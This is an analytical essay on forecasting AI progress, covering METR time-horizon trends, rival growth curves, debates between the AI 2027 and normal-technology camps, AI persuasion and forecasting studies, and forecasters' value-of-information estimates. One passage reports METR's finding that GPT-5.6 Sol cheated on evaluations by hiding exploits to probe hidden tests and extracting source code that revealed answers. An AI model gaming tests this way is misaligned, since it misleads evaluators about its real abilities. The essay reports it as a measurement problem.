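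The post also claims that METR overstates horizons at 80% reliability by about a factor of ten, because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspects that the post mixes tasks that people were timed completing with tasks whose length METR only estimated, so that errors in the estimates look like differences in difficulty. The choice of curve affects the forecast more than this dispute does. By the post's figures, accepting the correction delays the 125-year horizon by 10 months on the quadratic curve and 20 on the linear one, while switching between the curves moves it by about three years or more.

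### What hangs on the curvature

In the AI Futures Project's model, the shape of the growth curve depends mostly on the parameter for how much easier each doubling gets. By default, each doubling takes 0.92 times as long as the one before, and a value of 1 gives exponential growth. With the default settings, the model reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at essentially all mental work, in July 2034. Changing only this parameter, from 0.92 to 1, moves the date past 2045. With a second set of settings, hand-picked and giving very short timelines, raising the parameter from 0.85 to 1 moves superintelligence from December 2027 to November 2034.

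METR's readings would take a long time to separate 0.92 from 1. On the assumptions of the earlier example, if 0.92 is right, the expected evidence favors it by about 1.06 to 1 after a year and 61 to 1 after two years. These figures hold only if the exponential's supporter can't refit her line.

Because the data help so little, people argue about the number from first principles. An AI system that could do any task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon at 80% reliability. A finite horizon can become infinite in finite time only if its growth becomes superexponential at some point. METR's researcher calls this a good argument, though it doesn't show when the curve would bend or how sharply.

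AI systems may instead fail at long tasks because errors accumulate. Suppose a system makes an unrecoverable error on each step with probability q. Its chance of finishing n steps is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to one half at about n = 0.69/q. Halving q doubles this horizon, so if q falls at a steady proportional rate, the horizon grows as an ordinary exponential and stays finite unless q is exactly zero. Long tasks in METR's suite tend to have more steps and also to be harder, so either accumulated errors or greater difficulty could explain why success rates fall with length.

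### A curve that levelled off, and what happened next

Ge and colleagues, in a preprint also from February 2026, argued for a saturating curve. They fitted a logistic curve to the 15 systems that had led METR's series, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. Their fit put the inflection point in the past, on 6 June 2025, whereas METR had reported that a logistic fit puts it far in the future.

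Much of the difference comes from the scale on which each group measured error. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so GPT-2's few seconds count as much as GPT-5's two hours. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. On that scale the systems before 2024 all sit near zero, so the fit depends on the last half-dozen or so, which rise in nearly a straight line, as the middle of a logistic curve does. Their curve typically misses by about 5 minutes and METR's exponential by about 18. Ge and colleagues say such comparisons aren't fair, because each method minimises a different kind of error and they tested the curves on the data they had fitted them to.

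The simple logistic curve predicts a definite ceiling, twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The squared errors across all 15 systems sum to about 410 square minutes, so the curve misses no system by more than about 20 minutes. It was therefore at most about 2 hours 37 minutes when GPT-5 came out, and lower at the inflection point, which puts the ceiling below about 5.2 hours.

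For this test, the curve's ceiling needs adjusting because METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite in January, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. Raising the ceiling by 55% gives 8.1 hours. This favors the curve, since METR later corrected a mistake that had inflated recent estimates by up to 20%.

| System | METR's 50% horizon, hours | Divided by 5.2 | Divided by 8.1 |
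| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | About 6 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11, 71 or over 270 | 2.1, 14 or 52 | 1.4, 9 or 33 |

The three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol depend on how METR scores attempts in which the system cheated. Even the lowest is above the ceiling.

How strongly the data count against the logistic curve depends on the bound used for its ceiling and the figure used for GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose that each reading has an error of one doubling and that a rival curve predicted the last three systems exactly. With the lowest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, the evidence against the logistic is about 2 to 1 if the ceiling is 8.1 hours and 13 to 1 if it is 5.2 hours. If the right figure is 71 hours, the evidence is about 260 to 1 even with the higher ceiling. METR used the same tasks each time, so the errors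 aren't independent, which makes these ratios somewhat too high. But the curve's true ceiling is lower than either bound, which makes them too low.

METR's November 2026 update settles more of the question. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested systems on the longer tasks that METR had added. According to Newsroom America, the exponential trend continued on work that a program can check, which is very hard to reconcile with a ceiling of a few hours. Ge and colleagues had meanwhile published their argument at ICML, a machine-learning conference, under a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The simple curve behind that title has failed on METR's measure.

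Their more elaborate model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies a base-model curve by a reasoning curve, with inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. It tracks METR's original projection, which doubles about every seven months, until roughly 3 July 2026 and then flattens. A trend line through GPT-5 that doubles every seven months reaches about 6.7 hours by that date, or about 10 hours on the new suite's scale. The reasoning curve is at half its maximum at its inflection point, so the projected task length could at most about double from there.

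Mythos Preview had passed 10 hours by May. But the exponential forecast, with its seven-month doubling time, was also too low. On the new suite's scale it gives about 6.4 hours for February 2026, whereas METR measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The early 2026 measurements were therefore evidence against the pace that both forecasts shared. People who believe in exponential growth have since moved to a doubling time of about four months, and people who believe in saturation could likewise move the inflection point later. The two curves differ in shape only after July, when the saturation forecast flattens, and the November update is evidence against that flattening.

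METR had warned that fitting a logistic to its data would go wrong in this way, because small differences in the early data produce very different ceilings. For the same reason, the failure of one fitted ceiling is only weak evidence against a higher one. The saturating curve in the LessWrong post fitted data through GPT-5.2 as well as the other curves did.

### Why the readings get worse as the curves separate

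Rival growth curves diverge at the longest task lengths, where METR has the fewest tasks. The suite in use until the November update had about 230 tasks, and METR noted in a March 2026 review of its method that none was longer than 30 hours. To estimate the task length at which a system succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs both tasks that the system mostly solves and tasks that it mostly fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which is why the interval around its 12-hour estimate extends to 66 hours.

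The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. The statistician who works with METR says that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks were timed by a person who completed them. METR estimated the rest, and it found in a review that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Because of these errors, the tasks listed as longest are likely to be ones whose length somebody overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the systems that solve them.

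The review works out how far Opus 4.6's horizon would move under other reasonable choices.

| Choice | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
| --- | --- |
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Score every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 h |
| Adjust for noise in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Use only tasks that METR keeps private | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

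In the second row, better performance on easy tasks lowers the horizon because METR's formula uses one slope for the whole success curve. A few careless failures on trivial tasks make that slope shallower, which raises the estimated success rate on long tasks, where there are few tasks to correct it. The private tasks give a lower figure mostly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the gap just shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

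These errors distort a comparison of curves more than their size suggests because they vary between systems. The noise adjustment makes little difference to 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5 but cuts the estimate for Opus 4.6 by more than a third. An overestimate that grows towards the end of a series looks like acceleration, so the uncorrected points show signs of superexponential growth, some of which come from measurement error. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, has similarly argued that METR could have misjudged the 2025 speed-up if it consistently overestimated or underestimated the length of its longest tasks. Lee concluded in April 2026 that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact.

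Cheating makes this worse. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the system hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this system than in any other public system it had run on its standard set-up. Counting such attempts as failures lowers the estimated horizon, and counting them as successes raises it. The gap between 11 hours and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, or more than a year and a half of growth at the recent pace. In the earlier example, curves E and S were only 2.7 doublings apart after two years.

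Time-horizon measurements have also become less regular. In September 2026 METR's tracker listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent systems without a time horizon. That month METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks. One was a small-budget version of a contest to train a language model quickly, and another was to rate philosophical and conceptual arguments. Such results may be better evidence of whether AI can do research, but they cannot be plotted on the time-horizon trend that began with GPT-2.

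OpenAI's figures on its own researchers' work are a second data series by task length, and they make it harder to choose a curve. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Applying METR's formula to both groups gives a rough horizon at any reliability. The 50% horizon grew from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16. The two grew at different rates because the agents improved proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattened the success curve.

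This would explain why Naam, who uses the 80% figure, finds growth far slower than METR's trend implies, while OpenAI reports that success on two-to-four-hour tasks has doubled. The calculation rests on two points per date and on a formula that METR, in its own review, finds unreliable at the extremes. Because it covers only a start and an end date, it also can't show whether either horizon is growing exponentially, speeding up or levelling off.

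## Why do opposed camps find so few near-term predictions to disagree on?

Nobody can yet use METR's data to tell the rival growth curves apart, but people with opposed views can also look for disagreements by talking to each other. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* compared views in 2025 and found almost no disagreements that the next few years would settle.

### What each camp expects

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project expect AI companies to set off recursive self-improvement by automating their own research. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), their reply to the other camp, dates the start of this loop to some time in the next two to ten years. They give little weight to slow adoption elsewhere, because AI companies face little regulation, know how to use AI and already work with their newest models. The loop could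 therefore run inside these companies before hospitals and courts had adopted the technology. Superintelligent AI could then help remove the remaining obstacles, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, divide the path from an advance in AI to its effects on society into four stages: companies build models, companies turn the models into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limits, and the last can take decades. They point out that air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century. Most of these limits lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For this reason, they write in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that recursive self-improvement would not lead to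 superintelligence. They admit that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities keep improving quickly, so their view is hard to test with news about what AI can do. Interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, disappointed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor warned that these new readers might have misunderstood it. They think neither a weak release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view.

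The speed of near-term progress is some evidence between the two views, because *AI 2027* depends on fast progress, while Narayanan and Kapoor's normal-technology view is compatible with fast or slow progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the *AI 2027* view gives fast progress over some period a 90% chance and the normal-technology view gives it 50%. Fast progress would then multiply the odds in favour of *AI 2027* by 1.8, and slow progress would multiply the odds in favour of normal technology by 5. A reader who took GPT-5 as a sign of slow progress was therefore right to move towards Narayanan and Kapoor's view. But GPT-5 may not have been such a sign, since Narayanan and Kapoor say OpenAI was aiming for usability rather than a leap in ability.

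Data on AI adoption would separate the camps better if they agreed on what to count. Until they do, nobody can work out how much more likely the data are under one camp's model than under the other's. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but for tasks like transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor would count how many people use AI, for how long and for what. The AI Futures Project thinks hours of use are a poor guide to a technology's importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon.

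### Two days without a strong disagreement

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on the automation of AI research. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that the participants with strong views fell into two groups, one expecting rapid progress towards highly automated research and the other expecting slower progress that levels off much earlier. Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended. Over two days they looked for strongly held near-term disagreements and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini then brought the two camps together to write down what they agreed on, and Asterisk published the result as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in November 2025.

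The camps' models mostly coincide until AI approaches strong AGI, meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything humans do, faster and cheaper. Until then, they expect AI to behave like a normal technology, because when AI takes over one part of a job, some other part holds up the whole. They also agree that if somebody built and deployed strong AGI within ten years, the result would not be normal, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed.

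When Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland published *AI 2027* in April 2025, their median dates for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031. Those medians later moved to 2030, 2033 and 2035.

Toner and colleagues give another reason the disagreement persists. People with different views of the future also make different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data on automation may not settle the argument, and an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Toner and colleagues still want more data, because what outsiders know about automation inside AI companies comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures.

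The participants were looking for strongly held disagreements, but under Bayes' rule evidence can favor one view over another whenever the two assign it different probabilities. Two forecasters can agree that an event "probably" won't happen when one means a 45% chance and the other means 1%. The joint essay is full of such wording. It describes outcomes as possible, or as ones that none of its writers would be that surprised by. It gives no probabilities for these predictions, so the ones in the table are invented to fit the wording.

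| Event | *AI 2027* camp | Normal-technology camp | Evidence if it happens | Evidence if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI matches expert humans on most current benchmarks by the end of 2028 | 80% | 70% | 1.1 to 1 for *AI 2027* | 1.5 to 1 for normal technology |
| AI still books flights unreliably at the end of 2029 | 50% | 75% | 1.5 to 1 for normal technology | 2 to 1 for *AI 2027* |
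| Strong AGI arrives before 2029 | 25% | 1% | 25 to 1 for *AI 2027* | 1.3 to 1 for normal technology |
| AI independently discovers new science by early 2029 | 35% | 10% | 3.5 to 1 for *AI 2027* | 1.4 to 1 for normal technology |

Both camps think it likely that AI will do well on benchmarks but still book flights badly, and that neither strong AGI nor independent discoveries will arrive. If all four predictions hold, the ratios multiply to 2.4 to 1 in favour of normal technology, and the true figure would probably be lower because the events overlap. That is very little evidence for more than three years of waiting. Only the arrival of strong AGI has a large ratio, and that evidence would come too late to help forecast it.

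AI's high benchmark scores in 2026 favour neither camp, because both had allowed for high scores on tests including SWE-Bench (fixing software bugs) and all three versions of the ARC-AGI puzzles. However, they interpret the scores differently. Narayanan and Kapoor think that these benchmarks don't measure the real work they resemble. The *AI 2027* authors accept that there is a gap between the benchmarks and real work but think it is smaller, and they treat RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, as important evidence of how close the automation of AI research is. A high score on RE-Bench could therefore lead the *AI 2027* authors to bring their dates forward without giving Narayanan and Kapoor any reason to change theirs.

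The prediction about new science may already have failed. A forecaster writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI language models can now solve important open problems in mathematics. If that counts as independently discovering new science, both camps were wrong. With the invented numbers above, the evidence would then favor someone who had given such discoveries a 70% chance by 2 to 1 over the *AI 2027* camp and by 7 to 1 over the other. But the prediction doesn't specify whether mathematics counts as science, or whether an AI system works independently if people choose the problem and check the proof.

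### Forecasting world events

Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that their opponents reject. They argue that in many fields humans already perform about as well as anyone could, because the remaining error comes from chance. They therefore predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

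In their newsletter they explain that this limit isn't biological, since better data and training can improve human forecasts, and AI may supply some of both. In their view, forecasting differs from chess, where a machine gains a decisive advantage by calculating far more than a person can. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit should lie at the current human level. Somebody applying the same argument in 1980 would have placed it at professional pundits, and somebody in 2010 at superforecasters, the small group of unusually accurate forecasters whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified. But the project concedes that forecasting may have little room for improvement. This weakens the test, because the project can also accept a result in which AI ends up only slightly ahead.

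Until recently, professional forecasters comfortably beat bots. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of the evidence, reports that bots lost all four quarterly contests against professionals from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025. They lost by 11 points in the first contest and 20 in the last, although their loss in late 2024 was small enough to be due to chance. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, said that AI still wasn't better than its professionals and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

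AI then caught up on some measures. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that the best system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. This result is consistent with equal accuracy but doesn't establish it. On questions taken from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate their performance to the present. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputes the parity claim on these grounds in *Not So Fast*. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but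 the institute lists the same weakness among its own caveats.

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won one of Metaculus's seasonal forecasting cups for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. A Texan had built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* points out that the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and that the cup covers only four months. The questions also went well beyond geopolitics and included the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Telling the Future, whose author works with an AI forecasting company, describes such wins as "more like exhibition results".

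Neither result refutes Narayanan and Kapoor. The cup tested AI against a large field of entrants on mixed questions, while their prediction was about trained teams on geopolitical questions. The benchmark shows parity, which is consistent with their prediction that AI would not do meaningfully better. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls their predictions about forecasting and persuasion already falsified or soon to be, but for forecasting that is still premature. Parity wasn't a surprise either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* had extended a straight line through earlier scores and projected parity for late 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

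The camps disagree about what happens after AI matches the best human forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* suggests that the answer should be clear within a year or two, as AI either levels off at or slightly above the best humans or keeps improving far beyond them. Levelling off would be mild evidence against the AI Futures Project, given its concession, while a large AI lead would be stronger evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor. Such a lead might appear first on ordinary questions, since the experts interviewed for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought AI was still worse than the top superforecasters on conditional ones, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

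It would help if Narayanan and Kapoor defined "simple automated tools". Human forecasters already use AI for research, and a forecaster at the British company Mantic treats his firm's AI like another professional helping him. If an AI forecasting agent counts as a simple tool, a skilled human using one should rarely do much worse than the agent alone, so the prediction could hardly fail.

### Persuading people

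The evidence on persuasion is stronger. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. Most of the experiments tested opinions on British policy. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change with that of a control group that chatted about something non-political. The human persuaders could earn cash bonuses. The debaters among them, who included four world champions, chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

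| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters, after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

When the researchers limited the AI to the coached debaters' message length and writing speed, it was no longer more persuasive than they were. Without those limits, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 under them. Persuaders who made more claims tended to be more persuasive, whether they were human or AI. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

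The experiments on opinions don't test the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it, because none of these conversations tried to make people act against their own interest. The fourth experiment comes closer. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with the control group, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. Donating costs participants money, but giving a few pence to a children's charity is very different from, for example, falling for a fraud, which researchers could hardly try to cause in volunteers.

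The results do count against the reasoning behind the prediction. If humans were already near the limit of persuasion, AI could not have had an effect 50% larger than that of champion debaters. It also won through speed and volume, the kind of advantage that Narayanan and Kapoor associate with chess. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that their argument implied a 25% chance of AI winning such a contest by 2026 and the AI Futures Project's implied 75%. The win would then favor the AI Futures Project by 3 to 1, a higher ratio than any of the likely outcomes in the joint predictions would provide.

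Other findings from the same study support their view that ability and impact are different. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers note that it is hard to hold people's attention that long outside a paid survey.

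### The Olympiad bet

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent writers on AI risk, had the same difficulty several years earlier. Christiano expects AI's effects to build up fairly gradually, while Yudkowsky thinks an abrupt leap, or hard takeoff, is more likely. In late 2021 they looked for questions on which they would give different odds. Christiano (2022) explains in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that they also looked for something Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could make a surprising prediction too. They found no clean disagreement of that kind that would resolve "before the end of days".

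Christiano and Yudkowsky did differ on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano gave less than 8% to an AI system, built before the contest and working under its time limits, winning a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. If the figures are taken as 8% and 16%, a gold is twice as likely under Yudkowsky's view, so it would be one bit of evidence for him. A miss is about 1.1 times as likely under Christiano's view (92% against 84%), so it would be about an eighth of a bit for Christiano.

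Before the result, then, the bet was expected to provide very little evidence. If Yudkowsky's 16% was correct, his view would gain one bit with probability 0.16 and lose 0.13 bits with probability 0.84, an average gain of 0.05 bits. At that rate it would take about 87 independent bets to reach an expected 20 to 1 in his favor. The bet would have been more informative if Yudkowsky had named a higher figure. One commenter on Christiano's post gave 30%, which would have made a gold provide 1.9 bits.

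Christiano also stated roughly how a gold would change his mind. Together with the 8% chance he gave it, that implies roughly what he should believe after a miss.

| Christiano's probability | Before | After a gold | Odds multiplied by | Implied after a miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard takeoff | 30% | 50% | 2.3 | 28% |
| Transformative AI by 2040 | 25% | 40% | 2.0 | 24% |

The jump of twenty percentage points is only 1.2 bits, and the change for 2040 is exactly one bit. The jump looks much larger only because he started near the middle of the scale.

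In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental AI system had solved five of that year's six problems, just enough for gold. A prediction market on the bet's question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed it. He had separately given a 4% chance to AI solving the hardest problem, which under his rule was problem 6 in 2025. Neither system solved it, but Yudkowsky had never given a probability for that question, so the result doesn't help decide between their views.

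*We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, argues that AI systems' gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad revealed little about what AI could do. The coach of the American team rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems on a scale that runs up to about 50. The systems solved five problems rated between 5 and 25 and failed to solve the sixth, rated 50. Google's AI had already solved a problem rated 30 in an American contest and one rated 40 at the 2024 Olympiad, so the 2025 exam had no problems in the range that would have shown whether AI had advanced. Epoch AI did see progress in reliability, because the systems had one attempt at each problem and their five proofs had no logical gaps.

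Epoch AI's argument and the one-bit figure are compatible because they start from different dates. The bet compares forecasts from early 2022, when almost nobody had seen AI do such mathematics. By June 2025, earlier results had already provided much of the evidence that a gold medal would have given in 2022. If one forecaster put the chance of a gold at 80% that month and another put it at 90%, the announcement would have shifted the odds between them by a factor of only 1.1.

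Christiano had said that he would update less if AI won gold in only some of the four years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is roughly what happened. He had also called the bet a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in, with little bearing on whether AI progress is continuous. Another commenter thought that a gold should multiply an observer's odds by about 1.05 rather than 2, since neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky seemed to have spent much effort on the question. Christiano largely agreed, replying that the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while people want to know whose model of AI is right.

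## How much do forecasters expect near-term events to change their minds?

Christiano wrote down in advance how much an Olympiad gold would change his mind. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people to do the same for a few dozen events that might happen by 2030. The participants were on two sides of an argument about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity fails to recover for at least a million years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports their answers, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the study in 2025.

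### Eight weeks of argument

Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. The institute chose sceptics whose forecasts in an earlier tournament had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. The other eleven, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute picked them because it expected their forecasts to be above 10%. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view before they looked for questions that might settle their disagreement.

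The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said the reason was how seriously governments and the public had begun to take AI that spring, after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap very well. In a survey afterwards, each group stated the other's best arguments much as that group did, though a few people still felt that their opponents misunderstood them.

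Participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. The institute turned 33 of them into questions that took participants about ten minutes each, and wrote four others more carefully, which took about an hour. Participants gave the probability that each event would happen and their probability of catastrophe if it did. The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen, because the two conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must average to the forecaster's current probability of catastrophe.

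This rule means that a consistent forecaster can't expect to become more worried on average. If she now puts the risk at 0.1%, she can give at most a 10% chance to later putting it at 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. One sceptic, whose forecast was one in a hundred million, said on a call that there was perhaps an even chance of changing it within seven years, and that any change would almost certainly be upward. The sceptic then realised that the forecast must already be too low and multiplied it by ten.

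### Value of information

The value of information (VOI) of a question is how far a forecaster expects the answer to move her own forecast. Write U for the catastrophe and C for the crux event, so that P(U|C) is her probability of catastrophe if the event happens. The VOI is then an average of two Kullback–Leibler divergences, one for each answer:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C), P(U))

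For a forecast that moves from p to q, the divergence is

KL(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The most informative question possible would reveal whether the catastrophe happens. Its VOI would be 0.81 bits for someone who puts the probability at 25%, but only 0.011 bits for someone at 0.1%, because she is already nearly sure it won't happen. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also give each question's VOI as a percentage of this maximum.

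They illustrate the scale with a concerned forecaster who starts at a 25% chance of catastrophe and has found a good crux, an event she thinks is 20% likely. If it happens, she will drop to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will rise to 29.7%. Her starting odds are 1:3, so these updates imply likelihood ratios of about 0.2 and 1.27.

| | The event happens | It doesn't happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her probability for this answer | 20% | 80% |
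| Her forecast of catastrophe afterwards | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Likelihood ratio for catastrophe | 0.2 | 1.27 |
| Divergence from her old forecast, in bits | 0.178 | 0.008 |
| Share of the question's VOI | 84% | 16% |

If the event happens, the forecaster has 5 to 1 evidence against catastrophe, which Kass and Raftery would call positive. But there is a four-in-five chance that it won't happen, which would give her only about a third of a bit of evidence and raise her probability of catastrophe by less than five percentage points. On average, she can expect to learn 0.042 bits, about 5% of what she would learn from knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. An event with a 60% chance under one model and a 40% chance under the other provides 0.029 bits on average to someone who starts at even odds between them, or 3% of the maximum.

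This example represents a typical concerned participant's best question. The median value of each person's most informative question was 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics. Those figures are probably too high, because they use each person's highest of thirty-odd rough estimates, mostly made in ten minutes, and a careless estimate is as likely to be the highest as one for a good question.

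Taken one question at a time, the median values are much smaller.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | % of maximum VOI, concerned | % of maximum VOI, sceptics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 2.4 | 0 |
| Two major powers are formally at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.0 | 0 |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.4 | 0.9 |
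| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 0.3 | 0 |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| The US government requires tests of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% | 0 | 0 |

Each group's top question is whether people like themselves will change their minds. If alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, changed their minds, the sceptics would ignore it. One sceptic explained that people who think so differently, and whose arguments are unconvincing now, wouldn't become more persuasive by switching sides.

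Economic growth, which people often propose as an early sign of transformative AI, scored zero for the median member of either group. Many participants pointed out that American growth had passed 4% in the late 1990s without AI. Others thought that growth due to AI could be a bad sign, because it would show that AI was powerful, or a good one, because it would show that people controlled AI well enough to make money from it. AI ability in robotics, coding and forecasting scored under 0.5% of the maximum for the concerned group and zero for the sceptics.

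AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics. If those results meet the terms of the question in the mathematics row, they favour the sceptics by 2 to 1, because the sceptics had thought this outcome twice as likely as the concerned group did. Most people would have expected rapid progress in AI to favour the concerned group. By the groups' own figures, neither should change its view of the risk much.

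Some events would greatly change the sceptics' forecasts. For example, two incidents in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people would raise their median forecast from 0.1% to 1.3%. But they gave that a 0.25% chance, so its VOI was close to zero. The ranking of the questions is also uncertain, because each group had only eleven people. When the researchers redrew their samples at random, the order of most of the sceptics' lower-ranked questions was mostly noise.

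### Value of discrimination

A question can be informative to two people and still leave them as far apart as before. The value of discrimination (VOD) measures whether they should expect to end up closer. Rosenberg and colleagues define the disagreement between two forecasts, a and b, as what each forecaster would gain by switching to the other's view if the other were right, with the gains measured on a logarithmic score. The two gains are Kullback–Leibler divergences, and they add up to a simple expression:

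disagreement = (a − b) × log(odds of a / odds of b)

VOD = disagreement now − [p × disagreement if C + (1 − p) × disagreement if not C]

Here p is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the crux event, which the researchers calculate from the geometric mean of the odds. A positive VOD means the pair should expect to agree more once they know whether the event happens.

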